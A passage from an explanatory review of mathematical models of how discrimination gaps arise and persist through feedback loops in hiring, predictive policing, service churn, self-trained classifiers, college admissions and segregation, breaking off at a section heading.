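The simulation is less independent support for the theory than it may seem. Its regression uses regularization, a standard technique that pulls the estimated weights towards zero when there are few records. Baek and Makhdoumi call this a key driver of the results, since weights near zero make every applicant look average and the firm wants people above average. A firm that instead pulled its estimates towards another group's weights would still have a basis for hiring.

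### When old records keep their value

*On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2020) models a labour market in which many firms hire in turn, each choosing one person from a new set of candidates. The result of each hire stays available to all later firms. A candidate's skill is a weighted sum of observable characteristics plus random variation. The true weights are the same in both groups, but firms don't know this and estimate them separately for each group. Each firm hires the candidate with the highest estimated skill. Such models are called multi-armed bandits, after slot machines, because a player learns what a machine pays only by playing it.

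Early bad luck can make firms' estimate for one group much too low. Whether firms correct the mistake depends on how many candidates the other group supplies. With one candidate from each group per job, the majority candidate is sometimes weak enough that firms hire the minority candidate despite the low estimate, and they learn from the result. The total loss of skill over $N$ hires, compared with always choosing the best candidate, then grows roughly like $\sqrt{N}$, so the average loss per hire goes to zero.

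The result changes if one minority candidate competes with more than $\log_2 N$ majority candidates, where $N$ is the number of hires. Ten are enough for 1,000 hires, and 20 for a million. For a single observable characteristic, Komiyama and Noda prove that there is then a substantial chance of perpetual underestimation, in which no firm hires from the minority group after a short initial phase. The threshold is logarithmic because ten majority candidates are all below average only about once in 1,024 rounds, so the minority candidate may not get such a chance within 1,000 hires.

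They also ran 4,000 simulations of 1,000 hires each, with two minority candidates for each job and between two and 100 majority candidates. Perpetual underestimation was rare when the groups had equal numbers of candidates and became more frequent as the majority grew. For example, if the firms' estimated weight for the minority group is zero, a minority candidate gets the job only if every majority candidate's characteristic is negative. In the simulated population, 6.7% of people have a negative value, so this happens about once in 220 rounds with two majority candidates but less than once in 500 billion with ten.

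"Perpetual" therefore refers to a fixed number of hires. If the number of majority candidates stays the same and time is unlimited, an opening eventually comes, and whatever the firms learn from it stays in the records. The same holds for Baek and Makhdoumi's example if only its memory changes. If noise variance is one divided by the total number of past hires, in units of 100, that total can only grow, so the inactive state disappears and every group eventually reaches 15.9%. A group with 47 past hires would recover within a few years, but one with only five would need more than two centuries to add the next five, so permanent memory may not help anyone alive today.

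Memory also affects what temporary help can do. In Komiyama and Noda's model, 100 extra hires from the minority group add the same amount of information whether they are made all at once or over 100 rounds. In Baek and Makhdoumi's model, spreading them out adds less information, and help has a lasting effect only if it takes the group past the tipping point.

Komiyama and Noda propose a subsidy that makes firms act on the highest skill a candidate could plausibly have, which favours groups with few records. The subsidy can end once the records are good enough for ordinary hiring to keep improving them. They also examine the Rooney Rule, which requires firms to interview at least one candidate from each group. Interviews reveal more about candidates, so a minority candidate can win the job despite a low initial estimate of their skill. But the rule also excludes some strong majority candidates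 from the interview, even after firms know the true weights. In the simulations, dropping the rule after 100 rounds worked better than keeping it.

The kind of information firms receive can matter as much as how long they keep it. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* describes a model in which employers learn about two workers on the job. If they learn from breakthroughs, which reveal that a worker is good, an early disadvantage corrects itself. If they learn in a different way, two almost equal workers can have very different careers.

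### Noise as a fixed difference

In both hiring models, unequal accuracy results from past hiring. A simpler assumption is that employers just measure one group less accurately. Economists often trace this assumption to Phelps (1972), *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism*, though less reliable test scores for black applicants appear only as "a further case" near the end of that three-page article. Most of the article is about employers who believe that black applicants are less qualified on average, or that their qualifications vary more.

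The assumption has surprisingly little effect on pay. Fang and Moro (2010) explain in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* that employers who pay workers their expected productivity pay both groups the same on average, if the groups are equally productive. With noise variances of 1 and 2 again, a worker who scores two points above the average earns 1 more than average pay in the first group and 0.67 more in the second. A worker who scores two points below the average earns 1 less in the first group and 0.67 less in the second, so the differences between the groups cancel out on average.

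In *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, Aigner and Cain (1977) concluded that theories of this kind were unlikely to explain much discrimination. Later versions do produce a gap in average pay. In a model by Lundberg and Startz, described by Fang and Moro, workers choose how much to invest in their skills, and they gain less from investing when employers measure skill less accurately. With the same two noise levels, the second group would invest a third less.

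Hiring produces a gap without any of this, because a more generous estimate doesn't help low-scoring applicants if it is still below the threshold. If the firm requires an estimated skill of 1, it hires 7.9% of the first group and 4.2% of the second. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026), a large study of how employers respond to résumés, uses the same formula for callbacks and assumes noisier evaluations for minority groups. Baek and Makhdoumi's feedback loop also depends on a yes-or-no decision. If a firm hired everyone and adjusted only their pay, it would see everyone's performance, so its decisions would not leave any group without records.

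A model fails the exchange test if it gives one group a permanently higher noise level. Making the noise level part of the model's state fixes this, but adds an assumption about the world that may be false. Aigner and Cain cite evidence that the Scholastic Aptitude Test, an American college entrance exam, predicted grades less reliably for black students than for white students. A single comparison like this is consistent with both models. Distinguishing them would require data on whether predictions for a group improve as colleges admit more of its members.

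## Modelling how decisions change who is recorded and who stays

A firm that stops hiring from a group also stops learning about it. Data can also become lopsided when police record more crime where they patrol more, when dissatisfied users leave a service and no longer supply data, or when a program learns from its own output. All of this can happen without any change in people's qualifications.

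### Patrols that follow past records

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models one police officer who covers two neighbourhoods, A and B, whose residents are the two groups. Each day the officer visits A with a probability equal to A's share of all recorded incidents, and otherwise visits B. The officer discovers a crime with probability $\lambda_A$ in A or $\lambda_B$ in B, and adds it to the record. This is an urn model with one colour of ball for each neighbourhood. The colour of the ball drawn decides where the officer goes, and each discovery adds another ball of that colour.

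Suppose the crime rates are equal. If A has a share $x$ of the records, the next recorded incident comes from A with probability $x$, because the officer goes there that often and finds crime equally often in both places. On average the share therefore stays where it is, and nothing pulls it towards one half. It wanders by chance, but each new incident matters less as the record grows, so the share eventually settles. If the record starts with one incident in each neighbourhood, the chance that $k$ of the next $n$ incidents come from A is

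$$\binom{n}{k}\,\frac{k!\,(n-k)!}{(n+1)!} = \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

If each neighbourhood starts with one recorded incident, every final split is equally likely, including very unequal ones. In general, with starting counts of $n_A$ and $n_B$, A's final share follows a beta distribution, with density proportional to $x^{n_A-1}(1-x)^{n_B-1}$. If A starts with 60 incidents and B with 40, A's final share averages 60% and is between 50% and 70% about 19 times out of 20. Two neighbourhoods with the same crime rate can therefore receive permanently different amounts of policing, even though the model passes the exchange test.

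If the crime rates differ, the next recorded incident comes from A with probability

$$\frac{x\,\lambda_A}{x\,\lambda_A+(1-x)\,\lambda_B},$$

which is below $x$ whenever A has less crime. With rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, Ensign and colleagues show that the officer ends up going only to B, whatever the starting counts. This version fails the exchange test, since the modeller has assumed a fixed difference in crime. But the feedback loop turns a difference of one percentage point in crime into one of 100 points in patrols.

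It may take a very long time, though. A's record grows roughly in proportion to B's record raised to the power $\lambda_A/\lambda_B$, or 0.91. For the ratio of A's record to B's to halve, B's record must become $2^{11}$, or 2,048, times as long. If both records start with 100 incidents, that would take a single officer about 8,000 years.

The process is much faster if the system deletes old records. In their simulations, Ensign and colleagues deleted each record with a probability of 1% a day. They used data from the two districts of Oakland, California, with the most recorded drug crime, which had 609 and 379 past incidents and an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug crimes a day. If patrols were allocated in proportion to crime, the first district would get 56.7% of them. Over 1,000 simulated days, the model moved towards sending every patrol to that district.

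Reports from residents weaken the loop because they enter the record regardless of where the officer is. If reports and discoveries have equal weight, the first Oakland district's share settles at about 60%, close to the correct figure. If two neighbourhoods have equal crime rates, their shares eventually converge, however small the proportion of reports. This assumes that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere, which Ensign and colleagues consider generous.

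They also propose a correction. When a patrol discovers a crime, the system keeps the record only with a probability equal to the *other* neighbourhood's share. The chances of adding a record are then

$$x\,\lambda_A\,(1-x) \ \text{ for A}, \qquad (1-x)\,\lambda_B\,x \ \text{ for B},$$

so new records arrive in the ratio $\lambda_A:\lambda_B$ regardless of where the patrols go. With crime rates of 10% and 11%, A ends up with 47.6% of patrols. Survey statisticians do something equivalent when they give less weight to people they were more likely to sample. Residents' reports need no such discount. The correction deals with how often officers visit a neighbourhood but not with what they do there, so if they stop more people per hour in A, the record will still exaggerate crime in A.

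### Evidence from Oakland and Los Angeles

The Oakland data come from an earlier simulation in *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016), which examined an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sells crime forecasts to police forces. The algorithm treats crimes somewhat like earthquakes, in that each recorded crime temporarily raises the predicted rate in the same place. To measure drug crime independently of policing, Lum and Isaac combined a synthetic population of Oakland with a national survey of drug use. They estimated that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, yet two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other places.

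Lum and Isaac then ran the algorithm on police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar in both groups. This result involves no feedback, since the simulated patrols added nothing to the records. In a second simulation, they assumed that police would observe 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. The predicted rate in targeted places then rose further and further above the rate elsewhere.

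The 20% is an assumption, and The Markup (2021) points out that the study did not use predictions that PredPol had made for a police force. In Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, the company replied that it does not predict drug crimes because police can enforce drug laws selectively. The simulation is therefore better evidence of what happens when a force feeds such records into the algorithm than of what PredPol's customers were doing.

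*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) uses data from a randomized field trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 target areas, each 500 feet square, without knowing whether the algorithm or a police analyst had chosen them. The comparison covers 249 days with the algorithm's maps and 261 with the analysts'.

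The shares of black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day, either across whole divisions ($p=0.70$) or within the target areas ($p=0.40$). Arrests inside the target areas roughly doubled on algorithm days, but those areas also had more crime. Arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions and fell from 14.9% to 8.5% in the third.

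Two of the three authors co-founded PredPol, but the trial's design limits its relevance more than this conflict of interest does. The analysts may have had the same biases as the algorithm, in which case comparing them would show no difference. The trial targeted burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, which victims usually report, so the urn model would predict only weak feedback. Because the two methods alternated at random within the same divisions, incidents recorded under one could influence later forecasts under the other. A feedback loop that builds up over many rounds would affect both methods, and the trial could not detect it.

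### Users who leave

People can also remove themselves from the data. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, model a service such as speech recognition, whose users are more likely to leave the worse it works for them. A group is a set of users with similar data, such as speakers of one dialect, and the service need not know who belongs to which. If group $g$ has $N_g$ users with an average loss of $R_g$, then

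$$N_g[t+1] = N_g[t]\,\nu(R_g) + b_g,$$

where $\nu$ is the share of users who stay, which falls as the loss rises, and $b_g$ is the number of newcomers. After each round, the service retrains its model to minimize the average loss of its current users.

In the paper's simplest example, the model gives everyone the same number as its answer. The ideal answer is $1$ for group A and $-1$ for group B. A user's loss $R$ is the squared distance between the answer and their ideal, and the share of each group that stays is $e^{-R}$. The average of the users' ideals minimizes average loss, so if the groups are equally large, the answer is 0 and both have a loss of 1. This is an equilibrium if equal numbers of newcomers join each group, but it is unstable. A small lead for A moves the answer towards A's ideal, so more of A's users stay and more of B's leave. Each round multiplies a small imbalance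 by $3/e$, or about 1.10. With 1,000 newcomers per group in each round, a modest initial lead develops as follows.

| Round | Users in A | Users in B | Answer | A's users who stay | B's users who stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,700 | 1,500 | 0.06 | 42% | 32% |
| 10 | 1,910 | 1,370 | 0.17 | 50% | 26% |
| 20 | 2,730 | 1,190 | 0.39 | 69% | 14% |
| 30 | 5,560 | 1,070 | 0.68 | 90% | 6% |

By round 30, B's average loss has risen from 1.13 to 2.81, but the average loss over all users has fallen from 1.00 to 0.54. Creager and colleagues note that overall accuracy can improve when users leave, because the badly served group then counts for less. A company that tracked only the overall average would think its service was getting better.

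The outcome depends on how users react. If they are less patient, so that the share who stay is $e^{-2R}$, the multiplier is 0.68 and small imbalances die out, because most users in any round are newcomers, who arrive in equal numbers. The loop can also work without people leaving altogether. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes groups of users who get less relevant recommendations and therefore engage less.

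The groups in the model must differ in some way that prevents one model from serving both perfectly. If their data had the same distribution, every model would serve them equally well and no gap could arise. Hashimoto and colleagues let the groups' sizes change but not their data, so the difference is fixed and, strictly speaking, inherent. But it doesn't put either group at a disadvantage. In the example, the ideals are mirror images, and swapping the groups' starting numbers swaps what happens to them, so the model passes the exchange test. It would fail if one group's speech were also harder to recognize, or if fewer of its members arrived each round.

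Hashimoto and colleagues found the same instability in a simulated classification task with two groups of equal size. The first classifier served both about equally well, but random fluctuations eventually gave one group a lead, and in most runs the classifier's accuracy on the other fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. They propose training the model on the worst case among all plausible reweightings of the users, which in practice means ignoring users with small losses and concentrating on those with large ones. This protects any group above a chosen minimum size without identifying its members. In the simulation, it kept accuracy for the worse-off group at about 80%.

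Hashimoto and colleagues also tested the idea on text autocompletion, with tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. They trained five ordinary and five robust systems on different mixtures of the two. A thousand online workers each copied out ten tweets using one of the systems and said whether they would go on using it. The researchers used these answers to simulate who would stay. The robust method raised retention for African-American English from 70% to 85% and slightly reduced it for Standard American English. However, the workers may not speak the dialect they were assigned to copy, and saying they would stop using a system is easier than giving up their own phone keyboard.

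### Programs that learn from their own output

The third kind of loop doesn't need people to react. In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) trained chains of image classifiers in which each learned from labels that its predecessor had assigned. In one test, they coloured pictures of digits to create a majority and a minority group, and the classifiers had to separate 0–4 from 5–9. Accuracy fell by 10–15% over 40 generations. With digits from a harder set of images, the groups' gaps in demographic parity and equalized odds both grew by about 20 percentage points. The colours are arbitrary, but they had given the majority more of the favourable labels at the start, so the chain enlarged an existing gap.

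They also chained image generators. When these generators learned from generated pictures of celebrities' faces, the minority group eventually disappeared from their output. Mixing in an equal amount of real data slowed the decline considerably. An evaluator could easily miss the problem, because a classifier seemed almost perfectly accurate and fair when compared with its predecessor's labels.

Copying existing labels can enlarge a gap or preserve it, depending on how a program chooses between labels. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) gives the example of a program that labels photographs of women who could be either doctors or nurses. Two thirds of the existing labels say "nurse", and nothing in the pictures helps to tell the two apart. A program that picks the most likely label calls every woman a nurse, while one that chooses labels at random in proportion to the data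 still calls two thirds of them nurses.

If the example also includes men, with the proportions reversed, one third of their labels are "nurse" and the initial gap is 33 percentage points. If the program always picks the most likely label and its labels make up half of all new data, the data move towards 83% nurses among women and 17% among men, a gap of 67 points. Without any new human labels, the gap approaches 100 points. The program applies the same rule to both sexes, and only the starting data differ.

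Taori and Hashimoto prove a limit on this growth. Suppose that each round adds $m$ human labels and $k$ program labels, and that a newly trained program differs from its training data by at most $\delta$ on some measure of bias, with $\delta$ not increasing as the data grow. The total drift is then at most

$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta.$$

In their experiment on photographs of activities such as cooking, 70% of the people in the activities associated with women were female, but the first program labelled 90% as female. After 16 rounds, that share had risen to 97% when the program supplied four fifths of new labels, and to 95% when it supplied half. In activities associated with men, the share labelled male rose. In another experiment, where the first program matched its data closely, the bias grew by less than one point over 90 rounds. *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across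 Generations* (2024) likewise found that changes in bias depend on the dataset, the classifier and the quality of the image generator.

Results for language models are similarly mixed. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, trained a small model on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 occupations, and then for five rounds on biographies it had generated itself. The model generated these either by completing the opening words of real biographies or by writing new ones after seeing three examples. In half of the experiments, they kept training the same model from round to round, and in the others they trained a fresh copy each round. After each round, the model had to choose between two occupations for the subject of a real biography. The table gives an index of the difference between men and women in how often the model recognized the correct occupation.

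| Round | Same model, opening words | Same model, examples | Fresh copy, opening words | Fresh copy, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 17.5 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 18.8 | 17.4 | 16.4 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 18.2 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 13.9 | 18.3 | 19.7 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 13.5 | 17.9 | 18.9 |

The index was higher after five rounds in all four experiments, though only barely in one. Proskurina and colleagues conclude that training on synthetic text consistently amplifies bias. The rise in the first round is clear, but after that the index goes up and down by several points, and only the last column looks much like steady growth. Training on the human-written biographies had also raised the index, from 10.3 to 13.2, about as much as the first synthetic round added in most of the experiments.

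The second column also shows that a gap can shrink while the model gets worse. As the index fell from 18.8 to 13.5, the model's accuracy at recognizing occupations dropped from 79% to 72%. Its score on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge fell from 39% to 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options.

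## Modelling gaps that start by chance and last through group ties

Most of the gaps described so far grew out of unequal starting values. Chance can also separate groups that start equal, as in the urn model of police patrols. Pokharel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies*, study whether such accidental gaps last. Their model follows college admissions over many generations. Its two groups are the same size, follow the same equations and can be given the same starting values.

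### College places and luck

Each group is a demographic category with $N$ members in each generation. Each person is either a high type, with good prospects of success, or a low type. A group's qualification rate, $s_A$ or $s_B$, is its share of high types. The college can admit a share $\alpha$ of the whole population, always less than half, and it knows everyone's type.

Pokharel and colleagues want an admission rule that is meritocratic (no low type gets a place while a high type is waiting), fair (it satisfies equalized odds) and efficient (no place stays empty). They prove that only one non-random rule meets all three conditions. If there are more high types than places, the groups share the places in proportion to their numbers of high types. If there are fewer, every high type gets in, and the groups share the remaining places in proportion to their numbers of low types.

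Anyone who attends college ends up as a high type with probability $p$, whatever their starting type or group. Among those who don't attend, high types remain high types with a smaller probability $q$, and low types remain low types. The next generation inherits the resulting types.

Suppose each group has 1,000 members, the college has 600 places ($\alpha=0.30$) and $p=0.90$. By chance, 37% of group A and 17% of group B are high types. All 540 high types get in, which leaves 60 places for low types. Group B has more low types, so it gets 34 of these places and A gets 26. After college, A has 356 high types on average and B has 184, so the gap has fallen from 20 points to 17.

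On average, both groups approach a qualification rate of $\alpha p$, or 27%, from any starting point. This is because 600 students produce 540 high types, 27% of the population, and the leftover places gradually even out the groups' shares. Near this equilibrium, each generation multiplies the expected gap by

$$\frac{(1-\alpha)\,p}{1-\alpha p} = \frac{0.63}{0.73} \approx 0.86,$$

so the gap halves in about five generations. That is slow in human terms. If the groups start at 90% and 10% and $q=0.40$, the expected gap takes 18 generations to fall below five points, which is about 450 years if a generation lasts 25.

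A more effective college slows the return to near-equality even further. In simulations with 2,000 people per group, raising $p$ from 0.70 to 0.96 made the return take almost seven times as long, because few places open up for low types when nearly all graduates keep their status. With $p=1$, the same families would hold every place forever. Changing $q$ had little effect, because high types miss out on college only while there are more of them than places.

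Chance keeps creating new gaps because the number of graduates who succeed varies. In Pokharel and colleagues' approximation, this variation adds a random change with variance $2\alpha p(1-p)/N$ to the gap in each generation. Earlier changes fade as new ones are added, so in the example the gap fluctuates around zero with a standard deviation of about $0.46/\sqrt{N}$. That is 4.6 percentage points with 100 people per group, 1.5 with 1,000 and 0.5 with 10,000.

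Scarcity makes these fluctuations larger relative to the average qualification rate. With places for only 10% of the population and 100 people per group, the standard deviation falls to 2.9 points, but the average rate falls to 9%. Pokharel and colleagues also recorded the largest gap in each run of 100 generations. With places for 10% and only about ten people per group, at some point nearly all the high types came from one group.

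They accept that chance alone matters little in university admissions, where populations are large, and suggest looking at promotions within a firm or fellowships with few winners. Their other example, youth sport, fits less well. Older children in an age band get more coaching because they are physically ahead, so the gap starts from a real difference, not luck.

An early chance event in the police model can permanently determine how patrols are divided, whereas in the college model chance matters equally in every generation and has no lasting effect.

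### An advantage for whichever group leads

A gap that starts by chance can last if success helps other members of the same group. In a second version of the model, Pokharel and colleagues give people outside college an extra probability $\epsilon$ of becoming or remaining high types if their group currently has more high types than the other. This is meant to represent the effect of contacts, role models and employers who prefer their own group.

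With $\alpha=0.30$, $p=0.90$ and $q=0$, the equations give the following long-run averages for a group that keeps its lead.

| Advantage $\epsilon$ | Leading group | Other group | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 27% | 0 |
| 0.01 | 30% | 25% | 5 |
| 0.03 | 35% | 20% | 15 |
| 0.10 | 52% | 7% | 45 |
| 0.15 | 60% | 0% | 60 |

An advantage of one percentage point produces a gap of five percentage points because the leading group's additional high types take college places that would otherwise have gone to low types from both groups.

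At $\epsilon=0.15$ the other group disappears from the college. To see why, suppose group A already holds all 600 places. Sixty of its students fail to become high types. The 400 members of A outside college produce $400 \times 0.15 = 60$ new high types, exactly enough to replace them, so A can fill the college again without a single low type from B. In general, exclusion requires

$$(1-2\alpha)\,\epsilon \ge 2\alpha(1-p), \quad \text{or} \quad \epsilon \ge \frac{2\alpha(1-p)}{1-2\alpha}.$$

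The college satisfies equalized odds throughout. It admits high types at the same rate from both groups as long as both groups have any, and in the end it rejects all low types from both.

The theorem behind these figures assumes that the same group stays ahead, which may not hold in a small population. With $\epsilon=0.01$ and 100 people per group, the long-run gap of five points is about as large as the usual random variation, so the lead would switch between the groups repeatedly.

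To check that the results don't depend on having only two types, Pokharel and colleagues also simulated 500 people per group with continuous abilities. Both groups' abilities start with the same normal distribution, with standard deviation 1. The college admits the people with the highest ability and raises their ability by 1 on average, and children inherit their parents' ability with some random variation. In each generation, the group with more students gets a small boost for its members outside college. Without the boost, the groups had about equal shares of college places after nearly 500 generations. A boost averaging 0.06 gave the leading group about 60% of places, and boosts of at least 0.24 often gave it over 70%. Adding college places reduced the imbalance but did not remove it.

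These simulated families pass on all their ability, however exceptional. Pokharel and colleagues suggest one possible extension in which ability tends to return to the average. They expect the same qualitative results but did not test this.

### Whether the advantage is symmetric

The advantage goes to whichever group is ahead. If the groups swapped positions, they would also swap the advantage, so the model passes the exchange test. In the model, neither group's members are inherently more able or more responsive to college.

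The model does assume that group boundaries matter. The leading group's success benefits its own low types but not low types next door who belong to the other group. Loury's imaginary professor ruled out unexplained preferences for one's own group, and the model would fail that stricter standard unless the modeller could explain where the boundary comes from.

Pokharel and colleagues' finding that even a minimal advantage creates a permanent gap also depends on the full advantage appearing as soon as one group leads. A group gets all of $\epsilon$ when it leads by one person and no more when it leads by thousands, so the smallest accident has the full effect. Suppose instead that the advantage is proportional to the lead, with $c$ points of extra probability for each point of lead. Near equality, each generation then multiplies the gap by about $0.86+0.7c$, where 0.7 is the share of the leading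 group outside college. The gap shrinks if $c$ is below about 0.2, so a ten-point lead would have to bring an advantage of at least two points to make equality unstable.

Finally, each group is equally likely to get ahead by chance. If 20 unconnected towns followed this model, the same group would be ahead in all of them only about once in 500,000 trials. A group that is behind almost everywhere has probably been held back by a shared history, or by links between the places.

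### Segregation and the cost of skill

*Group Inequality* (Bowles, Loury and Sethi, 2014) models a society in which knowing more skilled people makes it easier to become skilled. The two groups have the same distribution of ability in every generation and differ only in whom they associate with. Employers pay workers for their skills regardless of group, and nobody has trouble borrowing money for training.

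Let $s_g$ be the skilled share of group $g$ and $\bar{s}$ the skilled share of the whole population. The skilled share among the people a member of group $g$ knows is

$$\sigma_g = \eta\,s_g + (1-\eta)\,\bar{s},$$

where $\eta$ measures segregation. At $\eta=0$ people associate with the population at random, and at $\eta=1$ they know only their own group. A young person with ability $a$ trains if the cost $c(a,\sigma_g)$ is no higher than the wage premium $w$ for skilled work. The premium falls as skilled workers become more common, so

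$$s_g[t+1] = \Pr\big(c(a,\sigma_g[t]) \le w(\bar{s}[t+1])\big).$$

Suppose that both groups are at the same equilibrium, and let $\kappa$ be the number of points by which a group's skilled share would rise if the skilled share among its associates rose by one point and the premium stayed the same. A small gap between the groups makes a difference of $\eta$ times the gap in their associates, so

$$\text{next gap} \approx \eta\,\kappa \times \text{present gap}.$$

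Equality is unstable if $\eta$ is greater than $1/\kappa$. If $\kappa$ is below 1, small gaps close even under complete segregation.

The wage premium affects this condition only through $\kappa$. When skills become too common overall, the premium falls and discourages further training. But if one group gains skills while the other loses them, the average can stay the same, and then the premium doesn't change and can't correct the gap. Equality can therefore be unstable even if equal groups would settle at only one level.

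For a worked case, take two groups of the same size. Without any skilled associates, training costs \$50,000 on average, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of \$10,000. Each percentage point of skilled associates lowers everyone's cost by \$400. The lifetime wage premium is \$40,000 minus \$200 for each percentage point of skilled workers in the population. With $\Phi$ as in the hiring model, the equilibrium condition is

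$$s_g = \Phi(4\sigma_g - 2\bar{s} - 1).$$

The only equal solution is 50%, where the premium and the average cost are both \$30,000. About 1.6% of people have costs up to \$400 above that level, so $\kappa \approx 1.6$ and the threshold is $\eta \approx 0.63$. If the groups are the same size, equality is therefore unstable when more than about 81% of people's associates come from their own group.

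At $\eta=0.8$, where the figure is 90%, a gap of two points develops like this:

| Generation | Group A | Group B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | 49% | 2 |
| 5 | 53% | 47% | 7 |
| 10 | 61% | 39% | 22 |
| 15 | 79% | 21% | 57 |
| 20 | 89% | 11% | 78 |
| Long run | 90% | 10% | 80 |

If segregation then fell to $\eta=0.5$, the gap would shrink from 80 points to 58, 44 and 34 over the next three generations and eventually vanish.

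A gap can thus survive far more contact between groups than in Raab and Liu's model, because unequal costs recreate it in every generation.

*Segregation, Education Cost, and Group Inequality* (2023) extends the analysis to the general cost of education. It finds that higher costs make equality more likely to be unstable, and that low costs can prevent a gap even when segregation is high. The worked case fits this pattern over only part of its range. If the average cost without skilled associates were \$42,500 instead of \$50,000, 95% of both groups would train, and no gap could last even between completely segregated groups. Hardly anyone would be close enough to the margin for a few more or fewer skilled friends to change their decision. An average cost of \$57,500 would also keep the groups equal, but with only 5% of each trained, because training would be so expensive that hardly anyone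 would consider it.

### Integration and stereotypes

Employers in this model judge everyone's skills correctly. If they can't, segregation may combine with the self-confirming beliefs in Coate and Loury's model. Chaudhuri and Sethi (2003) study this combination in *Statistical Discrimination with Neighborhood Effects*. Their employers see a worker's group and a positive or negative test result, and pay what they expect the worker to produce. Workers again decide whether to train, but the cost of training now depends on the share of their associates who are skilled, which the segregation formula above determines.

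Costs can therefore differ between the groups in equilibrium. Chaudhuri and Sethi still regard the model as consistent with Loury's anti-essentialism, because a person's surroundings affect their cost by the same rule in both groups. They take the level of segregation as given, so they don't explain why the groups live apart.

Under complete segregation, a stereotype can last if a single group has two stable skill levels, one low and one high. The groups could also both be at the low level or both at the high one. These equal states exist at every level of segregation, since members of equally skilled groups have equally skilled associates whomever they mix with. They also remain stable, unlike equality in Bowles, Loury and Sethi's model above its threshold. A group's pay here depends only on its own skill share, so one group's training doesn't reduce the other's reward. Whether an unequal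 state can also exist depends on the level of segregation. A small accidental gap between equal groups would fade, so a lasting gap needs a larger shock or an old stereotype.

When there is such a gap, a little integration gives the disadvantaged group more associates who are skilled and the advantaged group fewer. Skills then rise in the disadvantaged group and fall in the advantaged one, and employers' beliefs change accordingly. If integration continues, the unequal state may eventually no longer exist. Both groups then move to one of the equal states, where either both are more skilled than before or both are less skilled.

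The relative size of the groups helps determine which outcome integration produces. Suppose 10% of the disadvantaged group and 90% of the advantaged group are skilled. If the disadvantaged group is a tenth of the population, 82% of people overall are skilled. Before anyone changes their training decisions, complete integration raises the skilled share among the disadvantaged group's associates from 10% to 82% and lowers it among the advantaged group's associates from 90% to 82%. If the disadvantaged group is nine tenths of the population, 18% of people overall are skilled, so integration raises the share among the disadvantaged group's associates by 8 percentage points and lowers it among the advantaged group's by 72.

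The effect of integration also depends on how much each additional skilled associate reduces training costs. In Chaudhuri and Sethi's model, the range of training costs in a group shrinks by $\sigma_g^a$. When $a$ is below 1, the first few skilled associates reduce costs most, so the disadvantaged group gains a lot from contact and the advantaged group loses little. If $a$ is small enough, integration ends the stereotype and raises skills in both groups. When $a$ is large, an extra skilled associate mainly helps people who already have many, and integration can pull both groups down to the low skill level. At intermediate values of $a$, the stereotype may survive even complete integration.

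The published version, *Statistical Discrimination with Peer Effects* (Chaudhuri and Sethi, 2008), also finds that stereotypes can't last below a threshold of segregation and that skill levels may jump in either direction. In this version, the direction depends on the disadvantaged group's share of the population and on how training costs are distributed.

Estimating these effects for a real city would be difficult. Chaudhuri and Sethi note that the economist Charles Manski doubts the usual data can identify how much people influence one another, and that Michael Kremer doubts such influences do much to explain stratification. The early results of an integration programme would not reveal its eventual outcome either. In the model, skills at first rise in the disadvantaged group and fall in the advantaged one, whether the eventual jump is up or down.

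## Testing fairness rules in the models

A fairness rule changes only the decisions, unlike integration, which changes whom people know. To test a rule, a modeller replaces the decision step and keeps the rest of the model the same. In each round, the decision-maker chooses the most profitable thresholds that the rule allows, and people's behaviour or the data change in response, as before. The modeller runs the model until it reaches an equilibrium. It matters both whether the gap closes and at what level, since two groups can become equal because both get worse.

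In several of these models, a group's next qualification rate depends on its present rate and on the threshold it faces:

$$s_g[t+1] = \psi\big(s_g[t],\, \theta_g[t]\big).$$

A fairness rule works only by changing a group's threshold, $\theta_g$. Its effect depends on how much of the gap would remain if thresholds were equal and on whether lowering a group's threshold raises or lowers its next rate, both of which differ between the models.

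### One threshold for everyone

In Coate and Loury's model, $\psi$ does not depend on the present rate, because each cohort of workers decides whether to invest based only on the threshold it will face. Under a common threshold, both groups would therefore invest at the same rate in the next round.

In Raab and Liu's model, residents copy their neighbours, so a town's present rate still affects its next one. A common threshold leaves the ratio between the towns' odds unchanged.

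Raab and Liu also prove that, if the score distributions for qualified and unqualified people are the same in every group, a threshold policy satisfies equalized odds only if all groups face the same threshold. Coate and Loury make the same assumption about scores, so equalized odds would require a common threshold in their model too. Equalized odds therefore ends the gap after one round in Coate and Loury's model but preserves it in Raab and Liu's. Because error rates would be equal across groups in both models, a regulator who checked only those rates would miss the gap that remains.

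Perfect accuracy does not always prevent a gap from growing either. In the first tipping-point example, the gap between the two towns grew even though the bank made no mistakes.

### Parity and the incentive to qualify

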